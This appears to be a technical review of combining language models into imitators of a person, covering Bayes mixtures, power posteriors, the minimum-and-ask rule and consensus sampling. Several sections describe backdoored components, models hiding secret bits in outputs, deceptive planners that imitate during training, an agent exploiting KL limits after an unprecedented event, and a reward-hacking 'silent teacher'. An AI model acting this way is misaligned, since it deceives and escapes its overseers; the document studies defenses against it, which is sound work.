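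Another result by Rohatgi and colleagues applies to every kind of learner, including mixtures. It concerns *autoregressive linear models*, which calculate each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe, the error ratio of any efficient algorithm must grow roughly like some power of the text's length or of the number of features. This is an obstacle to learning from an infinite family of models. With eight already trained models, the difficulty is instead that none of them may be close to the person.

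### Lowering the learning rate

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name *Bayesian inference under misspecification*. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, summarises the standard result that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior settles on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, and more data generally doesn't fix the problem. Removing a single unusual observation can greatly change which model that is, because an observation with a very small predicted probability adds so much to the log loss. Some researchers have replaced KL divergence with Hellinger or total variation distance, but early versions of these methods had to estimate the true distribution from the data, which limited them to problems with few dimensions.

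The posterior may not even settle on the closest model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed this with a simple curve-fitting problem. About half of the data points were scattered randomly around zero, and the rest were exactly zero. The components were polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. A flat line at zero was the best component in every respect and had substantial prior weight, but the posterior did not settle on it.

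Yet with 100 data points the Bayesian average followed a wiggly curve. When model complexity had no upper limit, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data increased. The exact points caused the trouble, although they should have been the easiest to fit. When the researchers left them out, ordinary Bayes worked very well.

Their proposed repair is to raise each component's likelihood to a power η below 1:

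$$w_i(x) \;\propto\; w_i\, p_i(x)^{\eta} .$$

η is the learning rate of the aggregating algorithm. With η = 0.4, ten documents move the weights as much as four would under Bayes' rule. The *SafeBayes* method sets η from the data and lowers it when the posterior remains spread over components that disagree. In the polynomial example, it set η to about 0.4, and the predictions became nearly as good as those of the flat line.

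Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to what they call *hypercompression*. An average of many wiggly curves can have a shape that no single component has, so its log loss can be lower than the flat line's. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a mixture never beats its best component in total log loss, because we identify the best component only after seeing the data, and some complicated curve always fits past data closely. They conclude that ordinary Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants low log loss. The repair is for people who want something else, such as a small squared error. An imitator's designer is in a similar position, because they care about how the imitator behaves.

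For a short list of language models, though, a lower learning rate would probably change little. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once the posterior has concentrated, the predictions are almost the same for any fixed η. They found the same in simulations, including one with a misspecified regression model, and a lower rate helped only with small samples. This is consistent with the polynomial example, because the posterior there had failed to concentrate.

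In the coin example, Model B is typically about 28,000 nats ahead after 1,000 documents. With η = 0.4, its lead in log weight is about 11,000 nats, so it still has practically all the weight. A constant learning rate shrinks every difference by the same factor, so it cannot change which component has the lowest total loss.

A lower rate also weakens the mixture's own guarantee, because the regret bound becomes (ln N)/η. With 1,000 components and η = 0.4, the bound rises from 6.9 to 17.3 nats. The rate can also be hard to choose. One proposal is to simulate data from the fitted model at several rates and see which simulations resemble the real data. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check gives the same result at every rate in a standard Gaussian model with known noise.

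A lower rate could still be useful when the person has written very little and several components have predicted it about equally well. Otherwise its effect soon disappears. If one component's loss is 0.5 nats per token higher than another's, the odds against the worse component after a 100-token message are $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one, even with η = 0.4.

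## How a harmful component survives in the mixture

A component can predict a person almost perfectly and still be dangerous to sample from. Log loss depends only on the probability the component gave to what the person actually did, not on what the component would have done instead or how much harm that would cause.

### Rare departures

Suppose a component copies the person's distribution exactly, except that at each token it has a small probability p of departing and writing something harmful. It still gives each of the person's tokens at least 1 − p times the probability that an exact copy would give, so its extra loss is at most −ln(1 − p), or about p nats per token. After n tokens, its weight relative to the exact copy has shrunk by a factor of about $e^{-pn}$. Shrinking it a hundredfold takes

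$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{p} \approx \frac{4.6}{p} \text{ tokens.}$$

If the component departs once in a thousand tokens, 4,600 tokens are enough. If it departs once in a billion, the person has to write 4.6 billion tokens, which would take about 630 years at twenty 1,000-token emails a day.

An imitator that used this component and wrote at the same pace would depart about once every 137 years. That may be tolerable for a single user, but a company running a million such imitators would see about 20 departures a day.

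The comparison so far is with an exact copy, which the pool may not contain. If the best harmless component's loss is 0.01 nats per token higher than the harmful one's, Bayes' rule gives the harmful component nearly all the weight within a 1,000-token email, because it predicts better.

### Departures that the data never trigger

A component may also differ from the person only in particular circumstances, such as after a certain date or when a message contains a certain phrase. If the person's data include no such case, the ratio between the component's weight and that of an exact copy stays where the prior put it, however much the person writes. Someone who trains a component can deliberately plant this kind of behavior, which is known as a backdoor.

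Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to picking one component at random, so a harmful component writes the text with probability equal to its weight. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that this makes an ordinary mixture vulnerable to a single unsafe component. If one of eight equally weighted components plants a security flaw whenever a client asks for payment software, one in eight of those programs will have the flaw.

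Checking the output before using it may not help. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that hides a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture. With the right technique, nobody can detect the hidden number from the picture alone.

Scoring can catch some components that inspection cannot. Suppose a component hides the same 20-bit message in every document it writes. Only about one in a million of the person's own documents would contain that message by chance, and the component gives all the others probability zero. It therefore loses its weight almost immediately, provided the program scores it with the distribution it samples from. But if it hides the message in only one document in a million, it loses about a millionth of a nat per document, and the earlier calculation applies.

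### How often the mixture can be wrong

The ln N bound limits repeated errors as long as the person keeps supplying the true answers. Suppose one of 1,000 components with equal starting weights always gives the right answer probability 1. Whenever components with at least half of the current weight give the right answer probability zero, the mixture gives that answer probability at most 1/2 and loses at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The mixture's total loss cannot exceed ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908 nats, so this can happen at most nine times (6.908/0.693 ≈ 9.97).

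The same count applies to a simple voting rule that discards every component after its first mistake and follows the majority of the rest. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining components, so the rule makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) notes that the rule performs this badly when the minority is always right and nearly as large as the majority.

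Both arguments need a component that is never wrong. The voting rule breaks down once every component has made a mistake, which usually happens quite soon, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. The usual replacement reduces a component's weight after a mistake instead of discarding the component. According to *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), this guarantees at most slightly more than twice as many mistakes as the best component makes, plus a term proportional to log N. For a Bayes mixture, the limit on mistakes becomes $(L_i + \ln N)/\ln 2$, where $L_i$ is the best component's total loss. If the person is partly random, $L_i$ keeps growing, and so does the limit.

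Harmful components can err at different steps. Suppose each of the other 999 components assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer at one step, and that step is different for each component. If the imitator samples an answer at every step before the person reveals the right one, it has a 1/1,000 chance of error at the first step, 1/999 at the second, and so on up to 1/2. The expected number of errors is about 6.5. A developer who instead follows one component until it fails, then switches to another, could be wrong 999 times if each component chosen happens to be the next to fail. Michael Cohen drew this contrast in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 online discussion of the first paper on imitation by Cohen and colleagues. Error bounds for a full mixture grow with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true component's prior weight, while those for the single most probable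 component grow with 1/w.

However, these bounds limit only the number of errors, and a single error may be a disaster. They also stop helping when the imitator works alone, because nobody then supplies the answers that would eliminate a harmful component. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a component able to plan when to stop imitating the person would err less than once in any feasible amount of training. Cohen replied that many such components would choose the same important moments, so one correction from the person could eliminate many of them. Christiano answered that moments chosen by many components would then be poor choices, and that capable components would avoid them.

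### Where such components might come from

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how much prior weight harmful components would have in a pool of all programs. Christiano would not be surprised if the shortest intended program were 100 bits longer than the shortest effective harmful one, which would give the harmful program $2^{100}$ times the weight of the intended one. Cohen guessed that the intended program would be shorter, because a harmful one has to work out what the person would do and decide when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a program's subroutine is not always simpler than the program, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

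With a finite list of trained models, the developer sets the prior weights directly, so program length no longer matters. The ratio then depends on how many of the listed models are harmful. Eight models fine-tuned from one base model could all share its backdoor, and then no weighting would help.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would produce a harmful imitator without anyone intending it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very capable imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor one.

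One of the six opposing arguments Cohen and Hutter discuss is that a network might develop a planner with its own goal, which would imitate people during training in order to act differently later. They reply that the planner's only useful function during training would be to pass on the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A constant could do this equally well, so further training would tend to gradually remove the planner or put its parameters to better use. They add that this argument is not conclusive.

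This reply depends on training that changes the network's parameters. Bayes' rule changes only the weights assigned to finished components, so a harmful process already inside one of them stays intact. The reply also doesn't cover deliberate backdoors or harms short of extinction. And since no recording shows what a person would do with total power over others, the data can't distinguish between components that make different predictions about it.

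### A reward-seeking agent near the mixture

Ordinary sampling uses a harmful component only as often as its weight allows, but an agent trained for reward can use it much more often. Lambert's *Lecture 10* summarises a common way of training language models, in which the model maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is proportional to KL(agent ‖ reference). Practice differs when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

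If the reference is an imitator of trusted people, the KL penalty can be small even when the agent does something those people would rarely do. An agent that makes an event E certain, and otherwise follows the imitator, has a KL divergence of only −ln ξ(E), where ξ(E) is the imitator's probability of E. For an act with a probability of 1 in 5,000, that is 8.5 nats. If the agent raises the probability to only 10%, the divergence is about 0.53 nats.

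This calculation doesn't use the person's own probability for the act. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to an imitator that is close to the person without being close to the person. In the example by Cohen and colleagues mentioned earlier, the agent copies an imitator that occasionally does something the person never does, which makes KL(agent ‖ person) infinite.

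Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives probability zero. An agent allowed a total variation distance of 0.01 could take such an action up to 1% of the time if it were the most rewarding one, even if the reference were the person's exact distribution. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely.

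### The theorem about unprecedented events

Their main theorem concerns an agent held close to Solomonoff's mixture. Take an event E that has never happened before, such as the first message from a new kind of client. When it happens, there is a policy that earns more than any chosen expected reward v below the maximum, and whose KL divergence from the mixture over the whole remaining future is at most Δ ln 2 nats, where

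$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d .$$

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, U is the rule for adding up rewards, h is the history so far, and d is a constant that accounts for a few general routines, such as a search procedure.

The proof uses the modified copies in Solomonoff's pool that behave like the original programs until an event E. After E, each copy searches for a policy with an expected reward above v and follows it. No amount of data from before E can distinguish the copies from the originals. When E happens, the copies together have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior weight. By dominance, the mixture gives every later course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which implies the bound on KL divergence.

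The term K(vξ(h)) appears because the search needs a number that determines when it stops. The term is smaller than it looks because the agent can choose v, so the number only has to be roughly right. For a history of a million tokens, about 22 bits specify the number's order of magnitude and another 7 specify it to within 1%, plus a little overhead.

If Δ is 200 bits, the policy uses at most 139 nats, or 0.00014 nats per action over a million actions. A stricter limit on the total might prevent this, but it would have to hold for the agent's whole life. The agent can also leave its allowance unused by imitating the person until a suitable event occurs.

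More data from the person helps very little. As simple events occur, they stop being unprecedented, so later unprecedented events take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the time itself as the event. For example, the agent's billionth action has never happened before, and "one billion" takes very few bits to describe. They conclude that an imitator meant to restrain a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

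The theorem matters only if policies with nearly the highest possible reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume this, giving the example of an agent that takes control of its own reward signal. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton support a milder version of this assumption. When the researchers trained models on an imperfect reward, the true reward first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the original model grew.

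### The version for a finite pool

A finite list of trained models doesn't contain a modified copy of every member, so the theorem does not apply to it. An agent can still imitate any component that is in the list. If component i has posterior weight $w_i$ when the agent takes over, dominance gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_x p_i(x)\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_i},$$

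where x is the agent's entire future. Following the most harmful of eight equally weighted components therefore costs at most 2.1 nats, and following one of 1,000 costs at most 6.9. An allowance of 20 nats is enough for any component with a weight above about two in a billion.

Evidence against a component raises the loss from imitating it very slowly. If a component departs once in a billion tokens, reducing its weight by a factor of 100 takes 4.6 billion tokens and adds only 4.6 nats to that loss.

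Developers often use a penalty instead of a fixed allowance. If the penalty is β units of reward per nat, imitating component i increases the agent's net reward whenever the extra total reward from doing so is more than $\beta\ln(1/w_i)$. The agent incurs this penalty only once in one long interaction, while the extra reward may keep accumulating.

A pool without harmful components offers limited protection. If every component assigns an act zero probability, no agent with a finite KL divergence from the mixture can take it. But language models rarely assign zero probability to anything. If every component assigns the act a probability of one in a billion, an agent allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from the mixture can still take it about 52% of the time.

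### The silent teacher

In the Mixtral experiment described earlier, an agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent, which shows how this can happen without an explicit mixture. A single network trained on many people's writing must assign some probability to many patterns of behaviour, so an agent can accept a penalty to start an unlikely pattern and then follow the network's own predictions to continue it.

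The unmodified Mixtral model wrote the student's lines, a small sentiment classifier scored each line from 0 to 1, and the conversation ended at 256 tokens. The usual fixed penalty per token either had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy or kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a set total KL divergence, and gradually raised the limit to 10 or 20 nats during training.

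An empty student reply earned 0.5, and empty exchanges used few tokens, so more of them fitted into the conversation. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, it could not make this switch, and it established silence less reliably.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It also judged the original more complex or unpredictable in 71% and 96% of pairs, respectively.

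Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens without changing the total allowance, which halved the allowance per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. If the average per token were what mattered, the agent should have become more like the original model. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

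The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from one task, one base model and six trained agents, three at each limit, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayes mixture, and the silence did not depend on an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether policies are simple because they maximise reward, which the theorem relies on, and silence is a simple policy whether or not it maximises reward.

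They also did not measure how often real teachers fall silent, so their claim that the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral is their own judgement. The claim seems plausible, but Mixtral's training data also included broken transcripts and other odd documents, in which long runs of empty lines may be more common. If so, the agent was partly exploiting an accurate prediction of unsuitable data, and a better imitator trained on the same data would not fix that problem.

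In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another thought that a reward might remain a good guide where past behaviour does not, since people could recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that they aim for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance.

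A reader also compared the silent teacher to the slightly altered images that fool image classifiers, and suggested checking that a conversation looks normal at several scales, such as token by token and in a short summary. The KL divergence between two distributions of summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts, so a second limit of the same size would add nothing if it applied to summaries of the same imitator's conversations. A second limit could help if it were stricter, or if it used a separate predictor trained on summaries of real lessons, because that predictor might give "the teacher said nothing" a much lower probability.

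## Combining rules that require components to agree

If one of eight components always puts a security flaw in a certain program, any combining rule that keeps the ln N bound for all eight must produce the flaw at least one time in eight. A developer who wants a stricter limit on harmful components has to give up the bound, at least for the distribution the imitator samples from.

The alternatives to averaging let the imitator act only when several components agree. When they disagree, the imitator asks the person, returns nothing, or shifts probability towards the outputs the components have in common.

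### Taking the minimum and asking the person

In their 2022 paper on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the person's own choices. At each step, the imitator then does the following:

1. It ranks the components by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept component gives that action.
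3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability θ it asks the person to choose.

Suppose a person would accept a meeting with probability 0.9 and decline it with probability 0.1, and the imitator has kept two components: the true one and one that gives each action probability 0.5. The imitator accepts with probability 0.5, declines with probability 0.1 and asks the person with probability 0.4. Including the person's answers, the total probability of declining is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14.

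As long as the true component is among those kept, the lowest probability m(a) for an action cannot exceed the person's own probability p(a). The total probability of the action is therefore

$$m(a) + \theta\,p(a) \;\le\; (1+\theta)\,p(a).$$

At any step, this imitator is at most twice as likely as the person to take a given action, so it never takes an action that the person would never take. A Bayes mixture has no such limit. In the earlier password example, the mixture reveals the password with probability 99.9%, whereas this imitator always asks.

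A harmful component can still lower the probability of an action the person would have taken. If it gives accepting the meeting probability zero, the imitator asks the person 90% of the time, and the total probability of declining rises from 0.1 to 0.19. So it can waste the person's time and shift behaviour slightly, but it cannot introduce a new action.

### How many questions the person must answer

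The true component can drop out only if its posterior weight falls below α. The earlier argument from Ville's inequality shows that the chance of this ever happening is at most α/w, where w is the true component's prior weight. With 1,000 equally weighted components and α = 0.00001, this chance is at most 1%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on questions. If $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step t, then

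$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum involves cubes, the imitator may keep asking questions forever, but less and less often. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, for example, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the person would answer about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

For the same 1,000 components, the right-hand side of the bound is about $2.4\times10^{19}$ times the number of actions. With two actions and one step per second, the imitator could keep asking at every step for more than a hundred times the age of the universe without violating the bound. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it is necessary.

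The other theorems assume that the true component is never dropped and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence from the imitator's history to the person's, KL(imitator ‖ person), grows at most in proportion to $t^{2/3}$ over t steps, so the average per step tends to zero. Ordinary Bayesian imitation does not control the divergence in this direction.

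Another bound limits the imitator's probability of causing any event that would be very unlikely if the person acted throughout. As the event's probability under the person tends to zero, so does its probability under the imitator. But the constants are again enormous. With two actions and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events that the person would cause less than about once in $10^{158{,}000{,}000}$ histories.

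In practice, the imitator may need far fewer questions. Suppose the person's tokens are fair coin flips and the only other component gives one side probability 0.57. The imitator asks about 7% of the time, or 70 times in a 1,000-token email, and each answer raises the log-odds of the true component by about 0.01 nats on average. After roughly 1,160 answers, or 17 emails, the other component's weight typically falls below 0.00001 and the imitator stops asking.

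Cohen and colleagues' own test also needed few questions. In it, a demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star, and the demonstrator chooses yes for each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

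In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients requested a recommendation at about three eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4% of the requests. The theorem's bound for these settings is about $2\times10^{50}$.

One run shows how cautious the rule is. After 1,000 steps, the component with nearly all the weight gave one recommendation a probability of 0.222, but the imitator would make it unaided with probability only 0.111, because a component with about one four-millionth of the weight gave it that lower probability. The task was easy in other respects. The true demonstrator was in the pool, and many wrong models soon lost all their weight because they gave probability zero to something the demonstrator did.

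### Choosing α, and a pool without the person

To choose α, a designer has to estimate the true component's prior weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. The estimate is easy for a finite list of trained models, because the designer sets the weights. With N equal weights, α = 0.01/N keeps the chance of ever dropping the true component below 1%.

The harder assumption to satisfy is that the pool contains an exact model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that if a bad event is unlikely under the best approximation in the pool, it will also be unlikely under the imitator, but they don't prove this.

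With language models, a wrong pool can make the imitator stop asking far too early. If one component's loss is 0.5 nats per token lower than the others', the odds in its favour pass 100,000 to 1 after about 23 tokens of the person's writing. Even with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, 65 tokens are enough to leave the imitator with only that component to consult. After that, there is no disagreement to prompt a question, so the imitator never asks, however badly the component predicts the person in new situations. Keeping several components regardless of their weights would prevent this, but the questions might then never become rare.

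### Objections from the 2021 discussion

When Cohen presented this work online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case in which the person has to answer many questions. There are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The imitator cannot tell in advance which decision is which, so it has to ask the person at all N.

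Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad and that the proven bound is worse. For a list of 1,000 models, 1,000 questions might be acceptable, but Christiano was thinking of all programs, where the correct one could have a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen replied that most wrong programs would fail immediately, since at least half of those with more prior weight than the correct one would mispredict the paragraph Cohen was writing. The number of questions would then depend mainly on the weight of harmful programs relative to the correct one.

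Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, proposed a rule that uses this ratio. The simplest version has two actions, and every component predicts one of them with certainty. The designer assumes that the harmful components' prior weights add up to at most ε. The imitator considers only the components that have never been wrong and compares the total prior weight behind each action. It takes the action with more weight if the difference exceeds ε or if no remaining component predicts the other action, and otherwise it asks.

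If an action leads by more than ε, the harmless components favour it on their own. The person answers on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where δ is the smallest prior weight the true component could have. Suppose at most 20 of 1,000 equally weighted components are harmful. Each of the first few questions removes nearly half of the remaining weight, so at most 35 components remain after six questions. Every later question removes at least one more component, so the person answers at most 40 questions in total, instead of 1,000.

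Christiano accepted this for people who always act predictably, and expected the number of questions to grow like (ε/δ)² for people who act partly at random. In a pool of all programs, ε/δ could reach the factor of $2^{100}$ that worried him. For a short list of trained models, ε/δ is the number of harmful models the designer allows for, provided the designer's estimate is right.

Another concern was that pausing to ask might not always be safe, since many well-behaved systems might stop at the same moment. Kosoy assumed that pausing is always safe but noted that one could question this.

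In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger objected that the paper had assumed the problem away by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah answered that Bayes' rule only selects among models, that the selected models can themselves be harmful, and that the algorithm prevents them from taking over with some probability. Hubinger withdrew the objection but remained concerned that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly. If so, they will often make the same mistake, and the imitator will detect no disagreement. Kosoy suggested varying the networks' random starting values, but this may not create enough variety, because models trained on the same data can learn the same errors.

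### Consensus sampling

Asking the person works only if they are available. Kalai and colleagues developed *consensus sampling*, which returns nothing when the components do not agree. It assumes that at least s of the k components are safe, though we need not know which ones. It relies on this assumption instead of learning from the person's data.

They start from the fact that a single extreme value can distort an average but not a median. Suppose we take the median of the probabilities that the components give to each possible output, then rescale these medians to add up to 1. If the safe components are in the majority, the probability of any set U of unsafe outputs is at most

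$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_{i\ \text{safe}} p_i(U), \qquad \Delta = \sum_y \min_{i\ \text{safe}} p_i(y).$$

The *overlap* Δ is 1 if the safe components are identical and 0 if no single output is possible under all of them. For two components, it equals one minus their total variation distance. If two of three components are safe, each with a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe output, and their overlap is 0.2, the median's risk is at most one in 100,000. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median.

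Consensus sampling is easy to run. In each of up to R rounds, the program draws a component at random, and that component produces an output y. All k components then score y, and the program accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities for } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities for } y}.$$

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

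Suppose three components each give a harmless program a probability of one in a million. The ratio is 1, so the sampler accepts the program. Now suppose one component gives a flawed program a probability of one in a million, and the other two give it one in a trillion. With s = 2, the sampler accepts the flawed program only about three times in a million.

The probability of drawing y is the average of all k scores. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest scores, which cannot exceed the average over the safe components. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest components. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the program runs without using one.

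With s = 1 and R = 1, the sampler outputs each y with a probability equal to the lowest that any component gives it, and otherwise abstains. This is the minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues, with every component kept and no person to ask. Its risk is no higher than that of the safest component, but one hostile component can force the sampler to abstain every time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method achieves a better combination of abstention and worst-case risk. They also show that a hostile component can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits into one output. This is because an equivalent procedure draws R outputs from the safe components, and the hostile ones can influence only which of these it returns, or whether it returns any. With R = 3, the limit is two bits. Both the leaked bits and the risk can accumulate over repeated use.

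An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s components to defeat the sampler. The method helps less against prompts designed to make models misbehave, because some of these prompts work on many models.

### The need for overlap

If more than half of the components are safe, more overlap means less abstention. For three components, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$ with $R$ rounds. Bringing this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which raises the bound on risk to 22 times the safe components' average risk.

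Kalai and colleagues tested the sampler on strings of 64 bits. One safe source produced zeros and ones with equal probability, the other produced ones with probability 0.52, and a hostile source produced strings with a hidden secret of up to 16 bits. The sampler suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones, because safe sources often produce a one-bit or two-bit secret by chance. The overlap of the safe sources is about 0.87, which implies that, for the 16-bit secret, the sampler abstains about 56% of the time with R = 1 and 6% with R = 5.

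Another test used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, with one of three sources hiding a 20-digit card number in ordinary-looking pictures. An average of the three would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none for 30 prompts, although with so few the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

Both safe sources in the image test were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source gave ordinary pictures probability zero, so by the formula each round should fail half of the time, and the sampler should abstain 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the time for R from 1 to 4. The observed rates of 37%, 23%, 10% and 0% are compatible with this, given the sample of 30 prompts. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, and it leaves out the main practical difficulty of getting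 different models to overlap.

Small differences between language models add up over a long text. If one component models each token as a fair coin flip and another gives one side probability 0.57, their overlap is about 0.03 for 1,000 tokens and two in a trillion for 10,000. At 1,000 tokens, the guarantee for s = 2 needs about 150 rounds to keep abstention near 10%, and at 10,000 the method is useless. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods.

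They expect overlap to be much higher for short, tightly specified answers. An imitator could therefore use consensus sampling to decide whether to accept an invitation and let an ordinary component word the reply, though that component could still hide something in the wording. They also suggest having a small trusted model write the text with hints from larger models, so that every version stays close to what the small model might have written.

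### Removing the option to abstain

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes *reliable consensus sampling*, which always returns an output. If all R rounds fail, the program keeps up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the components gave it, then returns the output with the largest total.

The risk bound then has an additional term,

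$$(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where Z is the chance of accepting an output in one round and ρ(U) is the risk of an unsafe output from the final step. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R. But if Z is one in a trillion, as it could be for long texts, the term is still almost equal to ρ(U) after a million rounds, and the paper gives no useful limit on ρ(U).

The final step can favour a hostile component. Take three components with s = 2 and R = 2, and suppose the two safe ones have no overlap. The program rejects both outputs and then returns the one to which some component gave the highest probability. If the hostile component gives its own output probability 1, the program returns that output whenever either draw produced it, which happens with probability 5/9. An ordinary average would return it with probability only 1/3.

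In the paper's experiments, the new method returned a safe component's output 77% of the time on average, compared with 13% for ordinary consensus sampling, but these percentages count every abstention as a failure. With fewer than half of the components unsafe, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 71.8% of the time, returned a safe component's output 20.4% of the time, and returned an unsafe component's output the remaining 7.8%. The new method never abstained, but 17.1% of its outputs came from unsafe components. When the unsafe components colluded, the unsafe share was 15.6% for ordinary consensus sampling and 32.1% for the new method.

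The new method returns far more usable outputs, but also about twice as many outputs from unsafe components. That seems a poor tradeoff for an imitator that can refer a decision to the person. The experiment simulated the unsafe components by altering the probabilities of ordinary Qwen models, and it classified each output by its source, not by whether it was harmful.

### From the minimum to the average

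The minimum and the average both belong to a family of *generalized means*. Chan and colleagues combine components with weights $w_i$ by

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where Z here rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting τ = 1 gives the average. As τ approaches 0, the formula approaches the product $\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$, and as τ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For τ of 0 or below, any component can veto an output by giving it probability zero.

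Suppose two equally weighted components give these probabilities to three possible replies:

| Reply | Component 1 | Component 2 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| No | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| An insult | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The product and the minimum make the insult much less likely. They also make "yes" more likely than it is under either component, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one shifts probability from the other replies to "yes". Cohen and colleagues' rule uses the same minimum without rescaling, so the imitator says yes unaided with probability 0.50 and asks the person with probability 0.39.

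Chan and colleagues prove that each mean is the distribution Φ closest to the components by a particular measure. The average minimises the weighted sum of KL(component ‖ Φ), which is large when Φ gives almost no probability to an output that a component might produce. The product minimises the weighted sum of KL(Φ ‖ component), which heavily penalises putting probability on outputs that any component would almost never produce. The minimum minimises the largest ratio Φ(x)/p_i(x) over all outputs and components.

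The product and the minimum give different results when applied to whole texts than when applied token by token. Chan and colleagues used GPT-2 to complete the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities token by token favoured vague completions such as "a great guy", because their first words are likely after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". Scores from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-completion scores and 0.09 with the token-by-token scores.

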